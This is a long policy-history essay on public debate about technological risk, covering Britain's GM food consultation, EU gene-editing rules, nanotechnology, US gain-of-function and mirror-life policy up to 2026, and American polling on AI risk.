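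These people had chosen to take part, so the organisers separately recruited ten small groups to represent everyone else. The steering board's report, reproduced in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, describes the recruits as "less emphatic and less definite" in their first response. Independent evaluators also commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI, which interviewed 1,363 people at home, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that only 36% opposed GM food. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, but the evaluators seem right that outright opposition was probably less common than the debate had suggested. The survey did support the volunteers on trust, since 79% agreed that bodies separate from government should regulate GM food.

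This is a general problem with open consultations. A minister who counts the responses will overestimate how many voters are angry, although the people who responded may be the ones most likely to act on their views.

The organisers also found that people who engaged more with the subject became more hostile. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) took this to mean that knowledge increases opposition. But the most worried people may have chosen to learn more, and Smith notes that detailed studies find only a very weak relationship between knowledge of the science and attitudes to it.

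In Switzerland, by contrast, two-thirds of voters rejected severe limits on genetic engineering in 1998, after two years of public discussion and a campaign by scientists, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *European Responses to Biotechnology*. Those limits would also have affected medical research. In 2005, when the question was only about farming, the Swiss approved a five-year moratorium on GM crops. Public discussion does not seem to push people reliably in one direction, and these votes fit the evidence that Europeans accept genetic engineering when they can see what it is for.

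It is hard to say what "GM Nation?" changed. Material from the Open University describes its timetable as rushed and too late, and the debate closed before the farm trial results appeared. In March 2004 the government refused to approve the GM beet and oilseed rape, which had done badly in those trials, and accepted the maize subject to conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks. The ministers' decision followed the wildlife evidence closely, so they might well have made it without a public debate. The prospect of few customers probably mattered more to Bayer.

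### Europe's rules on gene editing in 2026

Newer techniques let breeders change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old GM law covered plants made this way. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and EU legislators adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, so the old law still covers these plants.

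The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the rules, which create two categories of plants. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These will be exempt from the GM law. Breeders must list them in a public database and label the seed, but shops will not have to label the food. Category 2 is for plants with larger changes. These will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and labels, and national governments may forbid farmers to grow them.

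Parts of the law reflect the old argument. A plant that tolerates weedkillers or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. Organic farmers may not use either category, and breeders who seek category 1 status must declare the relevant patents. European legislators have relaxed the safety rules while keeping some protection for people who object on grounds of ownership and choice. Public opinion has softened more slowly. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that the share of Europeans reluctant about GM food fell from 66% in 2010 to 60% in 2019.

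### Nanotechnology and the fear of another backlash

While Europe was arguing about genetically modified soya, officials in Britain and the United States began to worry that nanotechnology would provoke the next public backlash. The best-known fear was "grey goo", a nickname for the runaway self-copying machines in Bill Joy's essay. The American engineer Eric Drexler had described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and Michael Crichton wrote a thriller, *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of such machines. In 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about grey goo, although he later denied using the phrase.

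A second, more practical worry was about the extremely small particles that companies were starting to put into sunscreens and other products. A material that is harmless in large pieces may behave differently in the body as a fine particle. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials.

That April, Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told a congressional committee that nanotechnology could suffer the same public backlash as GM food. At the same hearing, Langdon Winner, a political theorist, suggested that panels of ordinary citizens discuss the technology while it could still be changed. Colvin wanted research into the risks partly so that public fear would not ruin a promising industry, whereas Winner wanted the public to have some influence over what researchers built.

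President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. The law authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years and required officials to hold regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels. It also required a study of responsible development that was to consider self-replicating machines.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their working group's July 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, found no evidence that anyone would be able to build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. Drexler himself argued that year that useful molecular manufacturing would not need them. The group was more concerned about loose nanoparticles. It recommended that regulators treat them as new substances, that factories limit their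 release, and that companies list them on product labels. It also asked the government to pay for a public dialogue while people could still influence the technology.

### What the early discussions changed

The best-known British panel, NanoJury UK, met in Halifax, in northern England, in the summer of 2005. Greenpeace, *The Guardian*, a Cambridge University research centre and a team at Newcastle University backed it. About twenty residents first discussed a local issue they chose themselves, then spent several weeks questioning experts on nanotechnology. They wanted safety tests, plain labels on products that contained manufactured nanoparticles, and more openness about how the government spent research money, but they did not ask for a ban.

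The jurors had no power to decide anything, whereas the Cambridge city council had turned its citizens' advice into law in 1977. From 2013, the EU required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterials on their ingredient lists, but the Royal Society's group had asked for similar labels before the jury met. Public consultation had a clearer effect in 2008, when a British research council asked members of the public about medical uses of nanotechnology and used their answers to decide what kind of projects to fund. The largest American exercise that year, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, involved 74 people.

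Few people outside these panels took much notice, so the discussions can't explain why there was no backlash across whole countries. Nanotechnology also lacked most of what had made GM food controversial. It was a label for many unrelated products, such as stain-resistant trousers and computer chips, so campaigners had no single target. Customers could see what the trousers were for and could choose a different pair. There had been no recent scandal to make people distrust officials on the subject, and leading scientists had rejected the most frightening story.

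A scare about nanotechnology might have started in March 2006, when about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Some went to hospital. The manufacturer withdrew the spray, and German officials later found that it contained no nanoparticles. The story faded quickly. Pusztai's potatoes had injured nobody and caused a national uproar, so the amount of immediate harm did not determine the size of the reaction.

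Nanotechnology drew little public debate, but some of its materials may be dangerous. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes, thin fibres used in electronics and strong materials, into the abdomens of mice and saw damage like that from asbestos. The experiment could not show whether workers would breathe in enough fibres to fall ill. Still, in 2013 the American institute for workplace safety recommended a very low limit on nanotubes in factory air. It acted on the advice of specialists without any public outcry, but employers have no legal duty to follow its recommendations.

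## Research on dangerous pathogens and mirror life, 2001 to 2026

Biologists often need to learn how a germ defeats the body's defences before they can stop it. Much of this work is dual-use research, which is meant to do good but produces results that could also be used to do serious harm. The most disputed kind is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. People worry about the experiments that may make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more of the people it infects.

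In 2001 the United States had laboratory safety rules that grew out of the Asilomar conference, but no general policy on experiments that someone might misuse. In July 2026 the US government announced that it would no longer fund the riskiest of these experiments. Most people heard about this research only when something went wrong or scientists argued in public, so we can compare the dates of those episodes with those of the rules.

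### The mousepox paper and the anthrax letters

In the late 1990s researchers in Canberra were trying to make mice infertile because plagues of mice were ruining Australian crops. They altered the mousepox virus, which doesn't infect people. The new version unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and about half of the vaccinated mice.

The obvious fear was that someone might alter a human virus in the same way. The team discussed this danger before publishing the experiment in the *Journal of Virology* in early 2001, and one of the project's leaders told *New Scientist* that they wanted to warn people. The public only needed to know that an altered virus might defeat a vaccine to understand the warning, but the journal also printed the method because other scientists needed it to check the result.

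In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific committee later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

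Congress responded within months, passing a 2002 law that made laboratories register their stocks of listed pathogens and required security checks on the people who handled them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) increased its annual spending on biodefence research from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. An attack rather than a public debate prompted these measures, and some of them may have added danger. Many more laboratories began to work with lethal germs, and in 2009 congressional auditors found that no federal agency knew how many there were. If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the 2001 attack, the government was training more people who could carry out a similar one.

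### The Fink report and a board of experts

A committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had begun to study the misuse of biology before the attack. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra review before anyone did them or published the results. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a national board.

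The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. Its members were mainly scientists and security experts, and it could only advise. In 2007 the board proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research, but the government did not adopt such a policy for almost five years.

Few voters could have pressed for one, because few had heard much about synthetic biology, the attempt to design and build living things from standard parts. Hart Research, an American polling firm, asked adults how much they had heard about it. The share who answered "a lot" or "some" was 9% in 2008, 22% in 2009 and 26% in 2010, a few months after the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium that ran on a synthetic genome. By 2013 the share was 23%, so the publicity around Venter's experiment evidently did not keep awareness rising.

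In 2010, after interviewers described the field, about a quarter of people chose biological weapons as their main worry. Most still wanted the research to continue, while about a third wanted a ban until scientists understood it better. So people could form a sensible concern after hearing a short description, though they had rarely heard one before.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread between ferrets through the air. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had led similar work. The NIH had helped fund both teams, which hoped their results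 would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never asked for this before. *The New York Times* printed an editorial called "An Engineered Doomsday", and 39 flu researchers announced in January that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that people could discuss them, but the halt lasted a year.

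The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people, many of them flu researchers, to Geneva in February 2012. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets did not die after catching the virus through the air, and the authors had explained the benefits more fully. Nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to people who needed them. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export that required a licence, and he applied for one under protest.

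For about six months, while the methods remained unpublished, newspapers argued over whether anyone should do these experiments. This is good evidence that the public can debate research without access to the detailed methods. But nearly all the people who made the decisions were specialists, and some had a professional stake in the outcome.

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research that March, in the same week as the board's second vote. The board had proposed one in 2007, and the case for it had not grown stronger since, so the controversy is the most likely reason for the timing. But the controversy had also alarmed officials and scientists, and their concern might have led to the policy even without newspaper coverage.

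### A funding pause and a private review

In the summer of 2014, Americans learned of several lapses in government laboratories. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard University, joined other scientists in calling for limits on experiments that might create a germ that could cause a pandemic. Another group of scientists replied that the work was essential and that existing precautions were adequate.

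In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Over the next two years the advisory board and the National Academies held public meetings, and consultants wrote a risk-benefit analysis of about 1,000 pages. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, though proposals would now go through an extra layer of review (*Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, The Verge, 2017).

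A health department panel carried out that review, and the department did not name its members. In 2019 journalists at *Science* reported that the panel had approved experiments of the disputed kind without any announcement. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objected in *The Washington Post*. The debate that led to the review process had been fairly open, but the public could not follow the process itself, so later critics could not tell whether the panel was doing its job.

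### The dispute over the origin of Covid-19

The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for research on bat coronaviruses. The laboratory had received some American government money through a non-profit organisation. People therefore asked whether the virus had passed to humans from an animal or had escaped during research.

For about a year, it was hard to debate publicly whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. Its organiser, Peter Daszak, did not disclose in the letter that he ran EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the virus until May 2021. That month, 18 scientists, including Marc Lipsitch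 of Harvard, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman and the Yale immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, wrote in *Science* that both a laboratory accident and natural spillover deserved a proper investigation.

The origin of Covid-19 is still an open question. In 2025 a WHO advisory group thought the available evidence favoured an animal source, but said China had withheld information the group needed to rule out a laboratory accident. American intelligence agencies disagree, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The American public is more certain. In a YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds of adults thought the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory, including most Republicans and a smaller majority of Democrats. Pollsters seem to have asked much less often about risky pathogen research itself, so beliefs about the origin of Covid-19 have to serve as a rough guide to public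 concern about future experiments.

The dispute gave politicians a reason to act on a subject that had interested only specialists. It also tied the subject to blame. Many people came to treat support for a ban as a sign of what someone believed about Wuhan's role in the pandemic, even though a government does not need to know where Covid-19 came from to decide whether an experiment could start a pandemic.

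### The 2024 policy and the ban of 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader system of review that would begin a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days. According to Mondaq's summary, he also directed them to end American funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China, and to suspend the rest until a new policy was ready. In June the NIH told its grant holders that it would carry out both steps, according to the University of Maine.

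The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful and making it easier to spread. Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven appeared in the "excellent yet neglected" Fink report, published 22 years before the policy.

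The table compares the main American policies.

| Year | Research covered | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies |
| 2014 | The same | Committees at research institutions as well |
| 2017 | Work expected to make a potential pandemic germ more dangerous | A health department panel with unnamed members |
| 2024 (due to start in May 2025, replaced in July 2026) | More pathogens and more kinds of experiment | Institutions, then funding agencies |
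| 2026 | Any biological agent, according to the likely consequences | Federal agencies may not fund the dangerous work; an independent body with named members reviews borderline projects that seek federal money |

The new review body must publish an annual account of its recommendations, an improvement on the secrecy of 2017. Universities must set up committees of at least five people with scientific expertise, and the government encourages them to add local residents. Cambridge, Massachusetts, required an outside resident on such committees in 1977. If a university reports risky work funded by a company or charity, officials may treat the report as confidential business information.

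The policy also counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society. But journals can still decide how to handle a dangerous manuscript, and the policy only suggests that they consider stricter review. Its main controls apply before the experiment, when there is no result yet to suppress. This avoids the problem that arose in 2012, when the board had to consider withholding work that the scientists had already finished and described at a conference.

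It is much less clear that the ban makes a catastrophe less likely. It applies only to federal funding, and according to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would need a new law. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories could stop research the country needs to fight outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, one of the society's officers, would rather spend money on better laboratories and training. Infection Control Today (2026) reports similar warnings from other specialists. The policy does allow researchers to develop vaccines and treatments, so its effect depends a good deal on how officials interpret "dangerous".

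*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the NIH's suspension in place until the agency issues detailed guidance, which was still pending in early October 2026 and due in mid-November. Purely computational work remains legal and eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign organisation on an official list of concern. But the government will monitor how AI affects biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

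The NIH is consulting more widely on ordinary laboratory safety. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) invites anyone to respond by 19 October to a draft that would replace the 50-year-old recombinant DNA guidelines. Officials held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft. The public can still affect the decision, so this consultation is a better example of public debate than most of the arguments about Covid-19.

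### Al-Qaeda's memo

The strongest evidence that public alarm can do harm is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, sent to the group's military commander on 15 April 1999. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter obtained the computer containing it in Kabul after the Taliban fell in 2001. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly warning how easily someone could make them from ordinary materials. The Combating Terrorism Center (2010), at the US military academy at West Point, quotes the message and says that the two men began a programme the following month.

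Zawahiri's account clearly describes an attention hazard. Western officials had been trying to protect people by warning them about biological weapons. In November 1997, for example, the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. According to Zawahiri, warnings of this general kind drew al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons.

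One reply is that al-Qaeda already wanted such weapons. Harmouch (2026) describes this ambition as longstanding and notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. In March 1999, a month before the message, Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported that defendants in an Egyptian military court had confessed that bin Laden's followers had obtained biological weapons. Nobody has confirmed those confessions, and defendants in such courts may say what their interrogators want to hear.

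This reply answers only part of the objection. A group can want a terrible weapon for years without knowing which kind to try, and this one may have chosen because of Western alarm. But a single sentence in a message doesn't prove what caused the programme. Zawahiri was trying to interest a colleague in his idea, and "even the enemy fears this" is a persuasive argument. The Jamestown Foundation suggests other motives, including frustration with a stalled nuclear effort and a wish for weapons that might deter the United States.

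Defenders of public debate can also point out that al-Qaeda's programme achieved little. Its initial budget was $2,000 to $4,000, and the group is not known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon. The warnings had made the task sound much easier than it was. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, had trained scientists and far more money, but its biological attacks failed. A more accurate discussion that included this failure might have discouraged Zawahiri. But al-Qaeda's work ended partly because the United States invaded Afghanistan, so this case is weak evidence of what a group could do with more time and better tools.

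The same wave of concern also led to President Clinton's stockpile of medicines, which proved useful after the anthrax letters. Nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings, but officials could hardly have asked Congress to fund the stockpile without mentioning the threat.

People often try to resolve the problem by separating debate about policy from the publication of methods. Citizens can decide whether a government should fund an experiment, or how many doses of vaccine to buy, without knowing how to alter a virus. This separation does more to keep attackers from finding a method than to keep them from getting the idea. Zawahiri and his colleague planned their programme by studying Western biomedical publications, and a general warning would have given them no instructions. But Zawahiri said that the general warnings had caught his attention.

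The wording of a warning also matters. Cohen could have argued for better defences without telling a television audience that a bag of the agent would be enough. A speaker can give voters nearly all the information they need, and attackers much less, by explaining what the government should do and leaving out which weapon is cheapest or which defence is weakest.

### The warning about mirror life

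Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known organisms make their proteins from "left-handed" building blocks and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. Mirror life would do the reverse. No such organism exists. One could not evolve from ordinary life, because every important molecule would have to flip at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

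Some biologists wanted to make mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for this work, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The idea seemed interesting in itself and might have provided a way to manufacture long-lasting drugs. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how synthetic biologists lost enthusiasm as they consulted people in other fields. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working on a mirror cell, changed course in 2023, according to Common Dreams.

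In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably not harm mirror bacteria either. The scientists could not rule out that the bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. If this is right, mirror life would be the only existential risk among the dangers biologists have argued about since 1973.

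Most of the group had been sceptical at first. They admitted that their analysis was uncertain, but they didn't think the limited benefits justified the danger, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror organism. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror life without convincing evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create it. They wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

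The group included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists as well as people who had hoped to build the organism. The organisers of Asilomar had invited no ecologists, but in this group ecologists seem to have helped change the outcome before the public had heard anything about the issue. Relman helped to organise the group (Stanford University, 2024) and signed the warning, as did Medzhitov and Inglesby.

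### Why they published so early

The scientists thought the technology was at least ten years away and would need large investments and major advances. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that scientists rarely warn against something that some of them have spent years working towards.

Mirror life is close to an ideal case for David Collingridge's advice to keep options open. Hardly anyone's job depends on it, no company sells it, and no farmers have planted it, so stopping now would disrupt little. In an early debate, people often don't yet know enough to choose the right measure, but that is less of a problem here because the group asked them to refrain from one narrow activity, not to redesign an industry. Waiting for experience is also particularly unattractive. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the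 research organisation RAND, that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

An attention hazard still exists. A reader who had never heard of mirror bacteria now knows that leading scientists consider them potentially unstoppable, and a 299-page technical report explains why. Kalra and colleagues accept that someone might pursue mirror life in the belief that it would make a controllable weapon. But they think that secrecy is "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and that openness would help rival countries trust one another.

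The danger of publishing a warning about mirror life depends on who reads it. Al-Qaeda started its programme with a few thousand dollars, and no group like that could build a mirror cell with the technology of 2026. A state could fund an attempt, and states sometimes misread open discussion, as Soviet officers did when they took speculation in an American military journal for official policy. Kalra and colleagues seem aware of this. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to avoid statements that might set off a race. The idea was also in print long before the warning. *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*, a Ukrainian news article from Focus.ua, dates the first scientific warning about such organisms to 1992. The early warning therefore probably added little danger, though that judgement would change if building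 a mirror cell became cheap.

### Meetings, commitments and dissent

Members of the group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports another at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026, and adds that scientific advisers to the United Nations secretary-general warned that year of possibly catastrophic consequences. The original article had invited the public to join the discussion, but mainly scientists and officials attended the conferences. Newspapers did cover the article's warning, beginning with Zimmer (2024) in *The New York Times*.

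Scientists do not all agree about the threat from mirror life. The American National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a two-day workshop they held in September 2025 at the Fund's request. Karl Thompson, a participant, said that much of the evidence needed to judge the threat was missing and that opinions varied on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Nicholas Adams, who helped chair the meeting, thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. Romy Chakraborty thought it too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. British government advisers have also noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news.

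Most of this dissent concerns how likely the disaster is and how much related research to restrict, rather than whether to build the organism. James Smith, who represented the Fund, wanted clear stopping points at which researchers would pause and weigh the evidence. The doubters could accept that more easily than a ban on everything that might lead to a mirror cell. Some of the disagreement may last, because nobody can do the decisive experiment without creating the organism.

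The firmest commitment so far is in a footnote to the U.S. Government's policy of July 2026, which lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research the government will not fund. This came 19 months after the warning about mirror life, whereas the same policy's ban on other dangerous experiments came 22 years after the Fink report. Mirror life had few defenders, and the warning benefited from a ban that politicians wanted mainly because of Covid-19, so other early warnings may not succeed as quickly.

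Like the rest of the policy, the footnote does not bind private donors or other governments, and no treaty covers the subject. In October 2026, the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* called for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Focus.ua reports that no research team is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, but the Congressional Research Service found that China and the European Union had shown interest in the field. It could not establish how much either was spending.

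## How public awareness of AI risk changed, 2001 to 2026

At least in the United States, warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have reached a much wider audience than the warning about mirror life, which reached mainly scientists and officials. By 2025, nearly everyone in the country had heard something about AI. More people also became worried about it, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many voters began to rank AI among the issues they wanted politicians to deal with only after that rise in concern.

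There have been many polls, but the evidence for this sequence is still patchy. Our World in Data points out that most surveys about AI give only a snapshot, and that few pollsters have repeated the same question over many years. Comparing polls with different wording can't show whether opinion changed.

### Before ChatGPT

No one seems to have polled a national sample about the dangers of AI around 2000, so newspapers are the best substitute. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied coverage in *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to read passages about AI and judge how optimistic or pessimistic each one was. Coverage grew sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but fears of losing control of AI became more common towards the end of the period.

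In 2001, the *Times* wrote more about AI's promise than about its risks. This fits Bill Joy's complaint in 2000 that the public rarely heard about the danger, although readers' views may have differed from the coverage.

In 2018 two political scientists, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, asked 2,000 American adults whether AI that could do almost all economically important work better than a typical person would be good or bad for humanity. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that 34% of Americans thought such AI might be harmful and that 12% feared a catastrophe. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT was released, but respondents gave these answers only after the researchers had described the technology and offered catastrophe as a possible answer.

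Monmouth University's polls are a better measure of change because they used the same question twice. In 2015, 44% of American adults were worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In early 2023, 55% were. The second poll was taken about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether concern grew slowly over the eight years or quickly after ChatGPT came out.

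Pew's surveys about AI in daily life suggest that much of the change was quick. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was again 52% in 2026. ChatGPT gave people direct experience of a capable AI system, and newspapers covered it constantly, which may explain the rise. But people could be concerned about anything from job losses to poor customer service, so the surveys are weak evidence about fear of a catastrophe.

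In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaign organisation, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. That July the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the sentence on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, and 70% agreed with it. Kestin and Soares (2026) report this result in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and warn that the answer depends heavily on who is asked. When students at Harvard University asked 273 undergraduates about the same sentence in 2024, about 40% agreed.

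It is easy to agree that a danger should be a priority when the question doesn't mention other uses for the money. The sentence also makes AI seem more serious by listing it with pandemics and nuclear war. The 70% therefore shows that most voters did not find the idea absurd, though not that they thought extinction likely. This is still a real change from the years when Joy thought the idea's association with science fiction kept people from taking it seriously.

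### What people said in 2026

Several polling companies asked about AI in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll by the London firm Public First for *Politico*, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos. CBS News summarised its own survey in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Two more polls followed in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, and WHDH's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

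The table adds the 2023 poll and two from the months before the September warnings, one by YouGov in Britain and one by Blue Rose Research (2026), an American firm that works mainly for Democrats. Words in quotation marks are exact wording from the poll questions, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Date | Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 1,001 US voters | Is "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war? | 70% agree |
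| 4 December 2025 | YouGov | 1,287 UK adults | Could AI eventually pose a threat to humanity? | 75% concerned (29% very, 45% somewhat) |
| 22–25 January 2026 | Blue Rose Research | 8,559 Americans | Would AI "more intelligent than humans" be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people"? | 69% harmful, 17% beneficial |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
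| 16–18 September 2026 | CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 US adults | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most are worried |
| Ended 20 September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac | US adults | Could future AI systems threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
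| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos | US adults | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | US adults | How important is it that the government keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

The results for human survival range from 33% to 73%, but they are mostly compatible. In the *Politico* poll, 37% thought the risk was at least significant, close to the 33% who told ABC and its partners that it was high. Adding those who called it moderate brings the *Politico* total to 63%. Quinnipiac's figure is higher still because it measured concern, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can reasonably be very concerned.

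About a third of Americans therefore seem to think the danger is large, and another third or more take it seriously. The answers of the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain are harder to interpret. As reported, the question set no date, so some may have had a distant future in mind. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show dislike of AI.

People are more worried about other harms than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction ranked below all four. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News found the same order. A politician responding to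 these voters might concentrate on criminals and hostile states, and pay less attention to whether developers can control their own systems.

The same person can also have more than one of these worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *Terminator*, the film that one newspaper writer had used in 2000 to explain Joy's essay.

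### Wording, prompting and recent news

In three polls taken in the same month, the share of Americans who wanted to stop AI ranged from tiny to nearly half, depending on whether stopping meant permanently or temporarily and whether the pollster offered a milder choice. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

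Mentioning China has a less predictable effect. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of other countries. In December 2025 Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported an even wider gap among registered voters, with eight in ten choosing a careful approach over a rush to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet most people in the CBS survey said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans evidently want both, so they may not firmly hold the preference they give when a poll makes them choose.

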